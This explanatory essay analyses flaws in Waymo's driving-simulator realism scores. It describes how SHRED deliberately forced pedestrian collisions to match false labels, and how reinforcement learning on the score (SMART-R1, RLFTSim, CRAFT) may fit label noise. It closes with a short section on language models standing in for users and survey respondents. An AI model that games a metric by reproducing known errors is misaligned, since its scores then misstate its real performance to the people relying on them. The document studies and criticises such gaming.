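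| Independent stretches in 8 seconds | Best simulated probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 0.197 |

If the time steps were independent, averaging over them would make the score almost proper. But a car's speed hardly changes in a tenth of a second, and a driver who stops at a yellow light is slow for most of the 8 seconds. The motion features therefore probably also favour common behaviour too strongly, though less than the collision feature does.

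Suppose, using the recorded error rates, that 4.2 per cent of trajectories contain a collision, 16.3 per cent contain a road departure, and no simulator can predict which ones. A simulator that reproduces both rates exactly has an expected collision score of 0.92 and an expected off-road score of 0.73. One that never collides or leaves the road gets 0.96 and 0.84. With weights of 0.25 each, the second simulator's total is about 0.04 higher. In Liang's table of results for 2024, the top three simulators were less than 0.01 apart.

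A flawless driver therefore scores lower than a copy of the recording, but higher than a simulator that has the right failure rates and no information about the future. Consistent with this, *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that the collision score usually rises as the simulated collision rate falls.

Predictable errors have the opposite effect. If the map draws the road edge in the wrong place, so that most cars turning into a certain driveway appear to leave the road, a simulator scores higher by reproducing those departures every time. Cornelisse warns that beyond some point, optimising the score only tracks labelling noise. This is most likely where a model can predict the error from the scene. Later work optimised the score more heavily. A scenario generator added collisions to raise its score, and driving simulators were trained directly on the score.

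*Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) reports a related problem in simulations of longer periods. Scoring the numbers of road users entering and leaving a scene by likelihood wrongly gave the highest scores to scenes that nobody entered. The paper attributes this to a "mathematical artifact" of likelihoods on sparse data and scores those counts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares two whole distributions and is zero only when they are equal.

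### The designers' case

Montali and colleagues rejected simpler measures for good reasons. The average distance between simulated and recorded positions, a common measure, rewards exact imitation, but a driver at a junction usually has several reasonable options and the recording contains only one. Collision counts are no better, because a simulator can avoid all collisions by leaving every car parked. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers Waymo's score to that of nuPlan, another driving benchmark, for a similar reason. The nuPlan measures are mostly safety checks with fixed thresholds, which do not show whether the driving resembles human driving.

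The designers also have a reason to score a policy that never collides as less realistic. Several teams in 2023 built their simulators to avoid collisions, for instance by discarding futures in which cars hit each other. Montali and colleagues wrote that this "could be seen as trimming the tail of the distribution", because real traffic includes distracted drivers and occasional crashes. A self-driving car that plans poorly should sometimes crash in simulation. If all the simulated drivers around it react perfectly, they will prevent crashes that its mistakes would have caused, and the car will look safer than it is. Cornelisse acknowledges that Waymo presents the challenge as distribution matching, not as a test of which policy is fit to drive on the road.

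This argument is right if the recorded collisions are real. But one collision every few minutes is strong evidence that most are not, and Montali and colleagues say that the dataset has few examples of rare and dangerous driving. A simulator can't learn how people crash from tracks that overlap by mistake. The form of the score also works against the designers' aim, because even with perfect labels, a simulator that crashed at the true rate would score lower than one that never crashed, unless it could predict which scenes would end in a crash.

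Switching to the logarithmic score would make the score proper, but rare events would cause a problem. If the true probability of a collision is 1 per cent, even a perfect simulator produces no collisions in 32 rollouts about 72 per cent of the time. If the recording contains a collision in such a case, the logarithmic score depends mainly on the small constant added to empty bins. The CRPS would avoid this. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the simulated probability. In the earlier example, its expected value is 0.16 at q = 0.2 and 0.20 at q = 0. Lower is better, so the CRPS favours the true probability.

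The designers have evidence that the score rewards variety. They used Wayformer, a model that predicts how road users move, to generate 32 rollouts in two ways. Repeating the most likely future 32 times scored 0.338, while sampling different futures scored 0.421. An improper score therefore doesn't always favour a simulator that never varies. A single guess at an 8-second future is usually wrong somewhere, and the logarithm inside the time average penalises a histogram that misses the recorded values. However, nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from the collision and off-road features, because the repeated futures contained more crashes and road departures that the recordings lacked, so the result is weaker evidence that the simulator reproduced the variety of human driving.

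The score also does not capture errors that appear after its 8-second limit. Liang compared SMART, the top simulator in the 2024 table, with SUMO, a traditional rule-based traffic simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. SMART scored 0.751 and SUMO scored 0.653. Over 60 seconds, however, SMART's rate of leaving the road was 2.1 per cent and SUMO's was 0.7 per cent, while their collision rates were similar. In one scene, SMART's cars waited correctly at a junction for most of a minute, then turned left across oncoming traffic and caused several collisions.

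Cornelisse proposes separating safety from realism by treating collisions and road departures as hard limits in ordinary driving, and scoring the timing of behaviour as well as its overall distribution. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) moves towards this separation by reporting rates of collisions, road departures and traffic violations alongside the Waymo score, which makes it easier to see where a simulator improved or got worse. But a hard limit would exclude real crashes along with false ones, so developers testing how a car copes with careless drivers would need other data with verified collisions.

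## A scenario generator that added collisions to raise its score

In 2025, Waymo adapted its realism score to a harder task, in which entrants place the road users on the map before simulating them. *SHRED* (Fauth, Nguyen et al., 2025) describes a simple rule-based entry that came third. One of its rules made pedestrians collide, because the reference data contained collisions that almost certainly never happened.

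### The Scenario Generation Challenge

The competition ran from 31 March to 22 May 2025, alongside that year's Sim Agents challenge (Waymo, 2025). Entrants received a map, the recent states of the traffic lights, one second of the self-driving car's movement, and the number of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists to create. According to Waymo's *Scenario Generation* page, they had to produce 32 versions of each scene, with a starting position, a size and about nine seconds of movement for every road user.

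A simulated pedestrian in this task has no recorded counterpart, so Waymo could not score road users one at a time. Its program instead pools all the road users in a scene, across all 32 rollouts, into one histogram per feature. *Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics* (Fauth, 2025), a master's thesis written after the competition, gives the formula. The program averages the logarithms over every recorded road user in the scene, typically 40 to 50, and then exponentiates the average. Collisions and road departures each count for a quarter of the total, as in Sim Agents.

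Pooling changes what the collision feature rewards. Take an invented scene with 50 road users, five of whom have a collision in the labels, and a simulator that cannot tell which five:

| Simulated share that collide | Scored one by one (Sim Agents) | Pooled (Scenario Generation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The 0.50 figure assumes that the program gives a probability of 0.001 to an outcome that never occurs in the rollouts. Under one-by-one scoring, the simulator does best by never producing a collision. The pooled score is highest when the simulated share of collisions equals the labelled share, here 10 per cent, regardless of which road users collide. This is close to how a proper score behaves, but a proper score rewards agreement with the labels even when they are false.

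### Building the entry

SHRED stands for Synthesizing Rule-based Environments for Driving. Its developers, at the University of Tübingen and NVIDIA, wanted a simple baseline to compare with the scores of learned models. The program first sets how many objects to place off the road. It places every pedestrian there, adds enough vehicles to reach that number, and keeps all of them still. It then puts the remaining vehicles and the cyclists at random points on nearby lanes, rejecting any position too close to another object, and moves them along the lane centres.

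Fauth and colleagues tested successive versions on 430 validation scenes, with one rollout per scene. The interaction score combines collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision.

| Version | Interaction | Map | Motion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, 40% of objects off the road | 0.719 | 0.541 | 0.275 | 0.568 |
| Car-following model on lane centres | 0.705 | 0.530 | 0.484 | 0.599 |
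| With stops at red lights | 0.705 | 0.553 | 0.491 | 0.609 |
| With a learned estimate of off-road objects | 0.705 | 0.573 | 0.490 | 0.616 |
| With forced collisions | 0.723 | 0.572 | 0.490 | 0.624 |

In the constant-velocity version, cars keep their initial speed and heading, so some leave the road and some hit each other. The next version used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its target speed and from the distance and relative speed of the car in front. The motion score rose sharply, but the interaction score fell from 0.719 to 0.705. Fauth and colleagues found that it fell because their simulator now produced fewer collisions than the labels contained.

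The team then examined part of the training data and found that scenes with more pedestrians had more labelled collisions. They added a rule that made every second pedestrian collide in any scene with more than four pedestrians. This raised the interaction score from 0.705 to 0.723. Interaction makes up 45 per cent of the total weight, so the total score rose from 0.616 to 0.624. If the two distance and timing features stayed the same, the collision score rose from about 0.83 to 0.86.

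The gain is small, but so were the gains from changes that made the traffic more realistic. Stopping at red lights had added 0.010. After the competition, Fauth replaced the car-following model with a small version of SMART, the learned simulator that had led the 2024 Sim Agents table. The motion score rose to 0.510, the best of any version, but this contributed only 0.004 to the total, half as much as the forced collisions. The interaction score fell to 0.704, even with the collision rule in place, and the total came to 0.619. Fauth's explanation is that SMART needs a history of real movement, which the randomly placed cars did not have.

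All these figures come from the same 430 scenes, and Fauth and colleagues give no margin of error. The gain from forced collisions was also 0.008 when they added the rule to a version with a fixed share of off-road objects. The gain is therefore less likely to be a fluke of one configuration, though both comparisons used the same scenes.

### Where the labelled collisions come from

Fauth and colleagues found many vehicles in the recordings whose outlines overlap with another object's, which the program counts as a collision. The overlap often came from sensor noise or from a pedestrian that the tracking system wrongly detected inside a vehicle. Crowds probably add more overlaps, because people walk much closer together than cars drive. The program could count two people walking arm in arm as a collision even when the tracking is accurate.

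Fauth and colleagues conclude that the labelled collisions are probably all noise. A dataset of more than 500,000 scenes may well include a few real collisions, but these would not explain why labelled collisions become so common wherever there are many pedestrians.

The off-road labels have a similar problem. They depend only on the mapped edge of the road, so parked cars are labelled inconsistently, some as on the road and others as off it. SHRED estimates the number of off-road objects with a small neural network trained on about 9,000 scenes, with an average error of 5.4 objects. The network adds 0.007 to the total. Some of that gain comes from fitting the labelling rule, though the network presumably also learns something real about where cars park.

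Fauth and colleagues write in their conclusion that the score measures "conformity to labeling statistics" and not how realistic the scenes are. According to the thesis, the team exploited a flaw by deliberately causing collisions.

SHRED's rule matches the number of overlaps more closely but does not reproduce what caused them. Self-driving software works from tracked outlines, errors included, so a realistic simulation of its input should contain overlaps. That could be used to defend the metric, but it is a fair argument only for simulating tracking errors, which SHRED's rule does not do. A false pedestrian inside a moving car tests the software differently from two pedestrians who collide.

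Two other teams describe related problems in individual Sim Agents scenes. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* shows a recorded car that appears to hit the road boundary because of observation noise. A simulator trained by reinforcement learning avoided the boundary in every rollout, and scored well below one trained only to imitate recordings. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorded car that turns into a parking lot. The simulated car drove straight on and never left the road, but received a low map score. The paper also says that the score favours simulators that repeat collisions caused by sensor noise, but it cites the earlier paper for this, so it is not a separate finding. When one road user is considered at a time, as in these cases, a simulator gains from copying an error only if it can predict that error from the scene. In the pooled score, SHRED needed only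 a rough estimate of the number of errors.

### An average scene outscores the entry

To find out what a good score would be, Fauth and colleagues also scored the recordings themselves and several other reference cases on the same 430 scenes:

| | Collision | Off-road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes | 0.921 | 0.625 | 0.692 |
| Recorded starts and paths, car-following speeds, stops at red lights | 0.882 | 0.615 | 0.663 |
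| One average distribution for every scene | 0.880 | 0.520 | 0.633 |
| SHRED | 0.860 | 0.565 | 0.624 |

The recordings score 0.692, which is approximately the highest possible total. As in Sim Agents, even a perfect copy scores below 1, by an amount that depends on the scene. A perfect simulator gets a speed score of nearly 1 if every car in the scene is parked, but the best possible speed score is 0.25 if the recorded speeds are spread evenly over four bins. Fauth points out that this variation gives scenes unequal weight and makes a total hard to interpret without knowing the maximum for each scene.

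The car-following model with recorded starting points and paths gets a collision score of 0.882, compared with 0.921 for the recordings. Fauth and colleagues attribute the gap in interaction scores to the model's design, which makes it avoid collisions whenever it can, so it can't reproduce the false ones in the data.

For the average distribution, the team combined the recorded values of each feature across all 430 scenes and used the resulting ten histograms as the prediction for every scene. A motorway and a crowded junction therefore get the same predicted speeds, distances between objects and share of collisions. This prediction beats SHRED in total and on every feature except road departures.

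Nobody could have submitted the average as an entry, because entrants had to supply complete trajectories and the average has no road users in it. It also used data from the scenes on which it was scored, though with 430 scenes that advantage is probably small. Its result still shows how little of the score depends on getting a particular scene right. Replacing the average with perfect knowledge of every scene raises the total by only 0.059, from 0.633 to 0.692. Given the weights, the collision and off-road features, which have the least reliable labels, account for more than 60 per cent of that difference.

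Fauth and colleagues describe SHRED's 0.624 as notably close to the upper bound. A prediction that ignores the scene gets even closer, so the score is weak evidence that SHRED's scenes are realistic. The forced collisions look more important by the same comparison, because their 0.008 is about a seventh of the 0.059 gap between the average and the recordings.

The score still distinguishes poor simulators from better ones. Constant velocity scored far below the average distribution, and the winning entry scored 0.662 on the official test scenes. If those scenes are comparable to the 430, the winner's score was about halfway between those of the average distribution and the recordings, so the winner must have used information about individual scenes.

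### What the other entrants did

| Entry | Official total |
|---|---|
| SimFormer | 0.6623 |
| UniTSG | 0.6604 |
| SHRED | 0.6185 |
| infgen-full-large | 0.6030 |
| Waymo's baseline | 0.4928 |

Third place is a modest achievement because only four teams published results, but SHRED has fewer than 7,100 learned parameters, while the two entries above it have about 7 million each. The forced collisions probably did not affect its rank. If they raised its score on the test scenes by the same 0.008, SHRED would have scored about 0.61 without them and still finished third.

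There is no evidence that the other teams added collisions on purpose. *Simformer* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *UniTSG* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) both describe models that learn to generate scenes from the recordings, and neither mentions a rule like SHRED's. A learned model can still pick up false collisions unintentionally, because its training data contains them. Wang and colleagues also used the realism score on validation scenes to decide when to stop training, which would favour a version that reproduced the errors if that raised its score. But the published results give one combined interaction score per entry, so they do not show how often the simulated road users collided.

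Fauth and colleagues disclosed their rule and used it as an argument against the metric. Fauth proposes two repairs to the data. The first would count a stationary car close to the road edge as off the road, which would make the labels for parked cars more consistent. The second would drop scenes with labelled collisions, or at least remove the road users involved. This would also delete any real collisions, so nobody could use the cleaned data to check whether simulated drivers crash as often as human drivers.

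Both repairs have to cover the test scenes as well as the training data, or models will still score higher for reproducing the same errors. Entrants can clean their own training data, but only Waymo can correct the hidden recordings it uses for scoring. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, but according to its *Challenges* page, the leaderboards are still open to new entries.

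## Driving simulators trained directly on the realism score

Fauth and colleagues had to find the false collisions in Waymo's recordings before they could write a rule to match them. Reinforcement learning can fit such artifacts without anyone finding them first, because when the realism score is the reward, training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Developers began training driving simulators this way in 2025, with small gains in the score.

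### Why imitation was not enough

Most leading simulators learn by imitating recordings. SMART, the starting point for the systems described here, cuts each recorded path into half-second pieces called motion tokens and learns to predict the next token, much as a language model predicts the next word. During training it always continues from the recorded past, but in simulation it continues from its own output. A small error can therefore put a car somewhere the recordings seldom cover, where the next prediction is worse. CAT-K reduces this problem by running the simulator, picking from the K most likely tokens at each step the one that stays closest to the recorded path, and training the simulator on the result.

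Both methods still train the model to match tokens, but developers care about outcomes such as collisions. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, point out that these outcomes are rare and provide no gradient for ordinary training. Reinforcement learning can still use them because it needs only the score of each run.

Training a simulator on the realism score with reinforcement learning puts far more optimisation pressure on the score than using it once to choose among twenty finished simulators, because every update to millions of parameters depends on it. Waymo allows only three submissions to its hidden test scenes every 30 days, which limits how far teams can select simulators that fit noise in those scenes. But the scoring code is public, and teams can run it without limit on about 487,000 training scenes, which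 probably contain the same kinds of labelling error as the test scenes.

### SMART-R1

Pei and colleagues built SMART-R1 from a version of SMART with 7 million parameters. After imitation training and a round of CAT-K, they used the official score r as the reward and compared it with a fixed threshold:

A = r − 0.77

Training makes the simulated behaviour more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. A is +0.03 for a scene that scores 0.80 and −0.05 for one that scores 0.72. The threshold is roughly the starting model's average score. Training also penalises large departures from that model, and a second round of CAT-K then moves the simulator back towards the recordings.

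Pei and colleagues tested the stages separately. The displacement error in the table is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the 32 simulated paths.

| Training after imitation | Score | Minimum displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7725 | 1.434 m |
| CAT-K | 0.7734 | 1.398 m |
| CAT-K twice | 0.7730 | 1.419 m |
| CAT-K, then reinforcement learning | 0.7740 | 1.422 m |
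| CAT-K, reinforcement learning, CAT-K | 0.7746 | 1.419 m |

They conclude that reinforcement learning moves the simulator towards the score and the last round of imitation restores its fidelity to the recordings. The table supports this only weakly, because the last round barely changed the displacement error. The scores also differ by at most 0.0021, and the test used only 2 per cent of the validation scenes, or about 880. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives standard errors for the full validation set that imply a standard error of about 0.002 for a single score on a sample of that size, although comparing models on the same scenes is more precise than that.

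Further optimizing for the score did not always raise it. Three standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO, DPO and GRPO, lowered it from 0.7734 to between 0.7611 and 0.7701.

SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 on the official test scenes, ranking first on the leaderboard when the team submitted it. The version with CAT-K alone scored 0.7846. Given the published weights, the off-road feature accounts for about 0.0008 of the 0.0012 difference and the collision feature for about 0.0002. Roughly three-quarters of the gain came from the two features with the least reliable labels. Those features also measure the failures that reinforcement learning was supposed to fix, so the pattern fits either explanation.

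### RLFTSim and the leave-one-out reward

The official score gives one number to a group of 32 rollouts, without showing which of them helped. Ahmadi and colleagues solve this by leaving out one rollout at a time:

reward for rollout i = average of all the leave-one-out scores − score without rollout i

Suppose the leave-one-out scores of a group average 0.78, and the group scores 0.76 without rollout A and 0.80 without rollout D:

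A: 0.78 − 0.76 = +0.02

D: 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02

Training makes A more likely, because the group scores worse without it. A rollout can earn credit by covering a recorded speed that the others missed, so this reward somewhat encourages variety. But if the program exponentiates separately for each road user, the collision feature gives a rollout credit for matching the recording on whether that road user collided, even if the recorded collision is false and no matter how many other rollouts already match it.

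Ahmadi and colleagues trained with four rollouts at a time and tested the result on all 44,097 validation scenes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.7804 | 0.7830 |
| Motion | 0.4904 | 0.4924 |
| Interaction | 0.8032 | 0.8070 |
| Map | 0.9167 | 0.9182 |
| Minimum displacement error | 1.302 m | 1.315 m |

The standard error of the total score is about 0.0003, and a scene-by-scene comparison confirmed that the improvement was not luck.

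The displacement error grew by just over a centimetre, which hardly matters for testing a car. Ahmadi and colleagues also have a good argument against optimising this error. Once a simulated car has left its recorded path and got into danger, swerving back to that path may not be the realistic response. However, the increase could mean that the rollouts have become less varied. On a fifth of the validation scenes, the average error over all rollouts fell from 2.59 to 2.55 metres, while the error of the closest rollout rose from 1.30 to 1.31. This would happen if the rollouts had moved closer together, as an improper score encourages. The effect is small, and SMART-R1 had a lower minimum error than the CAT-K version on the test scenes, so training on the score does not always raise the minimum error.

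A comparison with a simpler reward is more informative. Ahmadi and colleagues trained another copy of the simulator only to avoid collisions and road departures:

| | Score | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% |
| Trained on the score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% |
| Trained to avoid both failures | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% |

The two trained versions collide equally often, but only one has a better score. The version trained to avoid failures left the road less often, but its map score on the full validation set fell from 0.9167 to 0.9117, probably because it stopped leaving the road in some scenes where the recorded cars do, either to turn into driveways or because the map is wrong.

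Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, had more success with a hand-made reward. Their simulator, R1Sim, gains reward for staying near the recorded path and loses it for any collision, including labelled ones. This raised SMART's total score from 0.7591 to 0.7675 and its collision score from 0.9601 to 0.9718, so a simulator can evidently improve its scores a good deal without copying false collisions. When training started from a CAT-K model, though, the total rose only from 0.7687 to 0.7688.

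RLFTSim's score also levelled off quickly, peaking after half a pass through the training data. By then it had closed less than a tenth of the gap between the starting model's score and the 0.829 scored by a copy of the recordings. Ahmadi and colleagues write that this saturation "may partly reflect inadequacies in the metric itself". There may also be little room left for improvement, since even a perfect simulator would score below 0.829, by an unknown amount.

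Ahmadi and colleagues report a score of 0.7867 for RLFTSim on the test scenes, but they give every model the maximum score for obeying red lights. Under that rule, SMART-R1 would also score 0.7867. Neither model has displaced imitation learning. In July 2026, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* still described the top of the leaderboard as mainly closed-loop and imitation models.

### CRAFT, which lowers both collisions and the score

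*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* is concerned with another fault in the recordings. A driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors can't detect. The data then contain the braking but not its cause, and a simulator learns to stop for no visible reason. The paper's method, CRAFT, steers a trained simulator away from bad behaviour without retraining it.

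To build CRAFT, the team ran a CAT-K simulator 32 times from each of 15,000 scenes. A rule-based program found collisions, road departures, traffic violations, unexplained stops, wrong-way driving and jerky movement. The team then trained a neural network, the evaluator, to rate each move between 0 and 1. During a simulation, CRAFT takes the 32 most likely moves, or tokens, for each road user and raises the probability of those the evaluator rates highly.

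The next table gives results on Waymo's benchmark. "Rules at each step" means the rules guided the simulator without the evaluator. "Best half" means the simulator produced 64 complete rollouts and the rules or the evaluator selected 32. The failure rates cover all valid road users, but the score covers only the self-driving car and up to eight others.

| | Score | Motion | Interaction | Map | Average error (m) | Minimum error (m) | Collisions | Off-road | Red lights |
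|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7630 | 0.4595 | 0.7948 | 0.8949 | 4.00 | 1.96 | 5.5% | 12.5% | 3.9% |
| CAT-K | 0.7647 | 0.4588 | 0.7993 | 0.8950 | 3.88 | 1.99 | 4.7% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| CAT-K, rules at each step | 0.7611 | 0.4508 | 0.7963 | 0.8919 | 3.89 | 2.37 | 4.2% | 12.6% | 3.5% |
| CAT-K, best half by rules | 0.7663 | 0.4588 | 0.8017 | 0.8960 | 3.88 | 1.95 | 4.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
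| CAT-K, best half by evaluator | 0.7654 | 0.4615 | 0.7997 | 0.8947 | 4.00 | 1.98 | 4.8% | 12.4% | 3.8% |
| SMART, best half by evaluator | 0.7643 | 0.4573 | 0.7990 | 0.8949 | 3.88 | 1.98 | 4.7% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 0.7189 | 0.3420 | 0.7583 | 0.8437 | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.9% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| SMART with CRAFT | 0.7190 | 0.3493 | 0.7630 | 0.8579 | 3.44 | 3.14 | 4.0% | 11.9% | 2.1% |

Guiding CAT-K with rules at each step cut collisions from 4.7 to 4.2 per cent but lowered the realism score from 0.7647 to 0.7611. CRAFT cut collisions further and scored lower still, at 0.7189. The team argues that the score rewards similarity to flawed recordings. In one of their examples, a recorded car slows and then disappears from the data after four seconds. CAT-K's car slows in the same way and stops in the middle of an empty road, which scores 0.612, while CRAFT's car drives on and scores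 0.510.

The example is a fair criticism of the recordings, but the table suggests another reason for the drop. Under CRAFT, the average displacement error is 3.55 metres and the minimum is 3.34, so the closest of the 32 rollouts is hardly closer than a typical one. For CAT-K alone, the figures are 3.88 and 1.99. CRAFT's rollouts must therefore be much more alike, and a lower score is appropriate for a simulator that has lost most of its variety. Applying rules at each step also raised the minimum error, though by less. Selecting the best half by rules improved both the collision rate and the score without raising the minimum error, so reducing collisions need not lower the realism score. These comparisons again come from 2 per cent of the validation scenes, so the smaller differences may be noise.

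The team's second evaluation covers every moving road user but leaves out stationary vehicles, which often overlap with other objects because of detection errors. The first three columns show 100 times the Jensen–Shannon distance between the simulated and recorded distributions. GUMP is an older simulator.

| | Speed | Turning speed | Distance to nearest | Collisions, road users | Collisions, scenes | Off-road, road users | Off-road, scenes | Traffic violations, scenes |
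|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56% | 5.2% | 1.59% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| GUMP | 4.78 | 5.41 | 11.36 | 4.06% | 36.3% | 3.80% | 26.9% | 32.7% |
| SMART | 1.07 | 3.23 | 0.56 | 3.13% | 15.1% | 2.52% | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| CAT-K | 1.02 | 2.96 | 0.53 | 3.41% | 15.7% | 2.54% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| R1Sim | 1.05 | 3.16 | 0.56 | 3.36% | 15.5% | 2.23% | 16.3% | 36.6% |
| CAT-K, rules at each step | 1.19 | 3.02 | 0.67 | 3.21% | 15.5% | 2.57% | 20.3% | 36.7% |
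| CAT-K, best half by rules | 1.09 | 3.15 | 0.55 | 2.72% | 12.8% | 2.39% | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| CAT-K, best half by evaluator | 1.09 | 3.18 | 0.55 | 3.12% | 13.9% | 2.45% | 17.9% | 34.0% |
| SMART, best half by evaluator | 1.09 | 3.16 | 0.55 | 2.83% | 13.0% | 2.29% | 17.7% | 35.3% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 0.92 | 2.20 | 0.69 | 2.46% | 10.8% | 2.26% | 16.6% | 26.6% |
| SMART with CRAFT | 0.91 | 2.20 | 0.72 | 2.60% | 11.9% | 2.06% | 17.1% | 25.9% |

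CRAFT looks much better here, with fewer failures and more realistic speeds. But its evaluator learned from rules against the same kinds of failure, so the lower failure rates are not independent evidence of realism. The speed comparison is more independent, but it pools all the scenes, so a simulator can match the overall speed distribution even if it produces nearly the same future 32 times in each scene.

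The recordings are a more believable standard once stationary vehicles are removed. Only 0.56 per cent of moving road users collide, whereas Cornelisse counted collisions in 4.2 per cent of trajectories among the dataset's prediction targets. Even at the lower rate, each road user would collide about every 25 minutes, so most of these collisions are probably still errors.

### Penalties for drifting from the original model

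SMART-R1, RLFTSim and R1Sim all use a drift penalty as a safeguard. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulator being trained and a reference model, multiplied by a coefficient λ. If p is the reference model's distribution over actions and R is the reward, the distribution with the best balance of reward and penalty is

q(action) ∝ p(action) · exp(R(action)/λ)

A large λ keeps the simulator close to the reference model, and a small one lets the highest rewards dominate.

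Pei and colleagues tried three penalty coefficients. The realism score was 0.7732 at 0.004, 0.7740 at 0.04, and 0.7724 at 0.4. If the weakest penalty had allowed the simulator to exploit the score, the score should have risen while realism fell. Instead, the score fell slightly, which looks more like unstable training or noise. The test is therefore no evidence that the penalty protects realism.

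CRAFT shows more clearly what happens without restraint, because it multiplies each token's probability by exp(βR), the same formula with β = 1/λ. CAT-K alone had collisions in 15.7 per cent of scenes.

| Strength β | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.3% |
| 2 | 10.8% |
| 5 | 14.3% |
| 10 | 19.4% |
| 20 | 31.1% |

At β = 2, the ratings can raise the highest-rated token's probability relative to the lowest-rated token's by a factor of at most about 7. At β = 20 the factor is nearly 500 million, so the ratings almost entirely determine the choice. Collisions doubled at this setting, even though the evaluator had learned to mark them down. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy fails outside the range where people have tested it. CRAFT also rates each road user's move against likely moves by everyone else, an approximation that should get worse when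 strong guidance changes all their moves at once.

A drift penalty limits the size of a change, whether the change improves realism or fits an artifact. It can also do little to prevent the loss of rare events. SMART-R1 penalizes the divergence of the new model from the reference. If the reference model produces an event 4 per cent of the time, eliminating it adds only −ln(0.96), or about 0.04, to that divergence. The reverse divergence, of the reference from the new model, would be infinite. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses this reverse version to keep self-taught drivers close to a model of human driving. With only 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. The realism score was not part of the reward, so it could still serve as a separate check.

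Neither version of the penalty corrects errors that the reference model has already learned from the recordings.

### An experiment to separate realism from label noise

The gains of SMART-R1 and RLFTSim may well be real. Interaction and map scores rose on scenes outside the training set, and RLFTSim's collision rate fell. Ahmadi and colleagues also show scenes where the original simulator hits a pedestrian or another car and the retrained one does not. But those scenes come from the same dataset, with the same kinds of labelling error. RLFTSim's final collision rate of 4.53 per cent is close to Cornelisse's 4.2 per cent for the recordings, though the counts used different scenes and programs, so the similarity may be a coincidence. We also can't tell from an overall rate whether the simulated collisions occur in the same places as the false ones.

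To find out, researchers could manually review a sample of validation trajectories with labelled collisions and pick out the false ones. They could then run the simulator from those scenes before and after training on the score, and count how often the same road user collides. If training improved realism, collisions should become rarer in those scenes, as they do elsewhere. If it taught the simulator to fit label noise, collisions should become more common, or at least fall by less than in scenes without a labelled collision. The validation set should contain thousands of false collisions, enough for this test.

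A more compute-intensive version would train two copies of the same simulator, one rewarded using the original labels and the other using corrected ones, and score both on corrected test scenes. If the copy trained on the original labels scores higher only under those labels, its advantage comes from fitting label noise. Researchers should also report failure rates for the road users that the score leaves out, since training on the score affects them only indirectly.

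Work on the red-light feature could start now. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, found that 71.7 per cent of the signal states in Waymo's data were missing or unknown. They filled these in, corrected others and published the new labels. Their changes cut the estimated rate of red-light running from 15.7 to 2.9 per cent. However, they inferred the signals partly from how the cars moved, assuming that most drivers obey red lights, so some of that reduction follows from that assumption. Correcting collision labels by assuming that drivers rarely crash would have the same weakness.

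## Language models that stand in for human users

Developers need someone to talk to a chatbot to test it. Recorded conversations can't react to a new version's replies, and recruiting volunteers to test every version is slow and expensive, so many developers have a second language model play the user. Some social scientists similarly ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. In both cases, the target distribution is what a population of real people would say or do.

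The easiest way to calibrate such a simulator is to rewrite its prompt, the instructions that describe its role and goal, until the output looks right. A persona adds details such as age, job or temperament to the prompt. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on messages that real users wrote. In reinforcement learning, the reward is often a score from another language model acting as a judge. Artifacts can come from the order and labels of the answers, the wording of the prompt, or the judge's biases.

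### Survey answers and school tests

In 2023, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner gave a range of language models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The answers depended heavily on the order of the options and the letters that labelled them, and models tended to favour the option labelled A. When the researchers randomised the order to cancel this bias, the answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the model's size or training data.

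Calibration could fit the order of the answer options instead of how people answer. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and a model picks the first option 60 per cent of the time, whichever option that is. The model matches the population exactly when "yes" is listed first, but only 40 per cent of its answers are yes when "no" is listed first.

Randomising the order removes this artifact from the simulator but exposes another in the score. A model that spreads its answers evenly over four options looks similar to any group whose real answers are evenly spread, and very different from a group in which 70 per cent choose the same option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in measures of whose opinions a model represents, models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to uniform.

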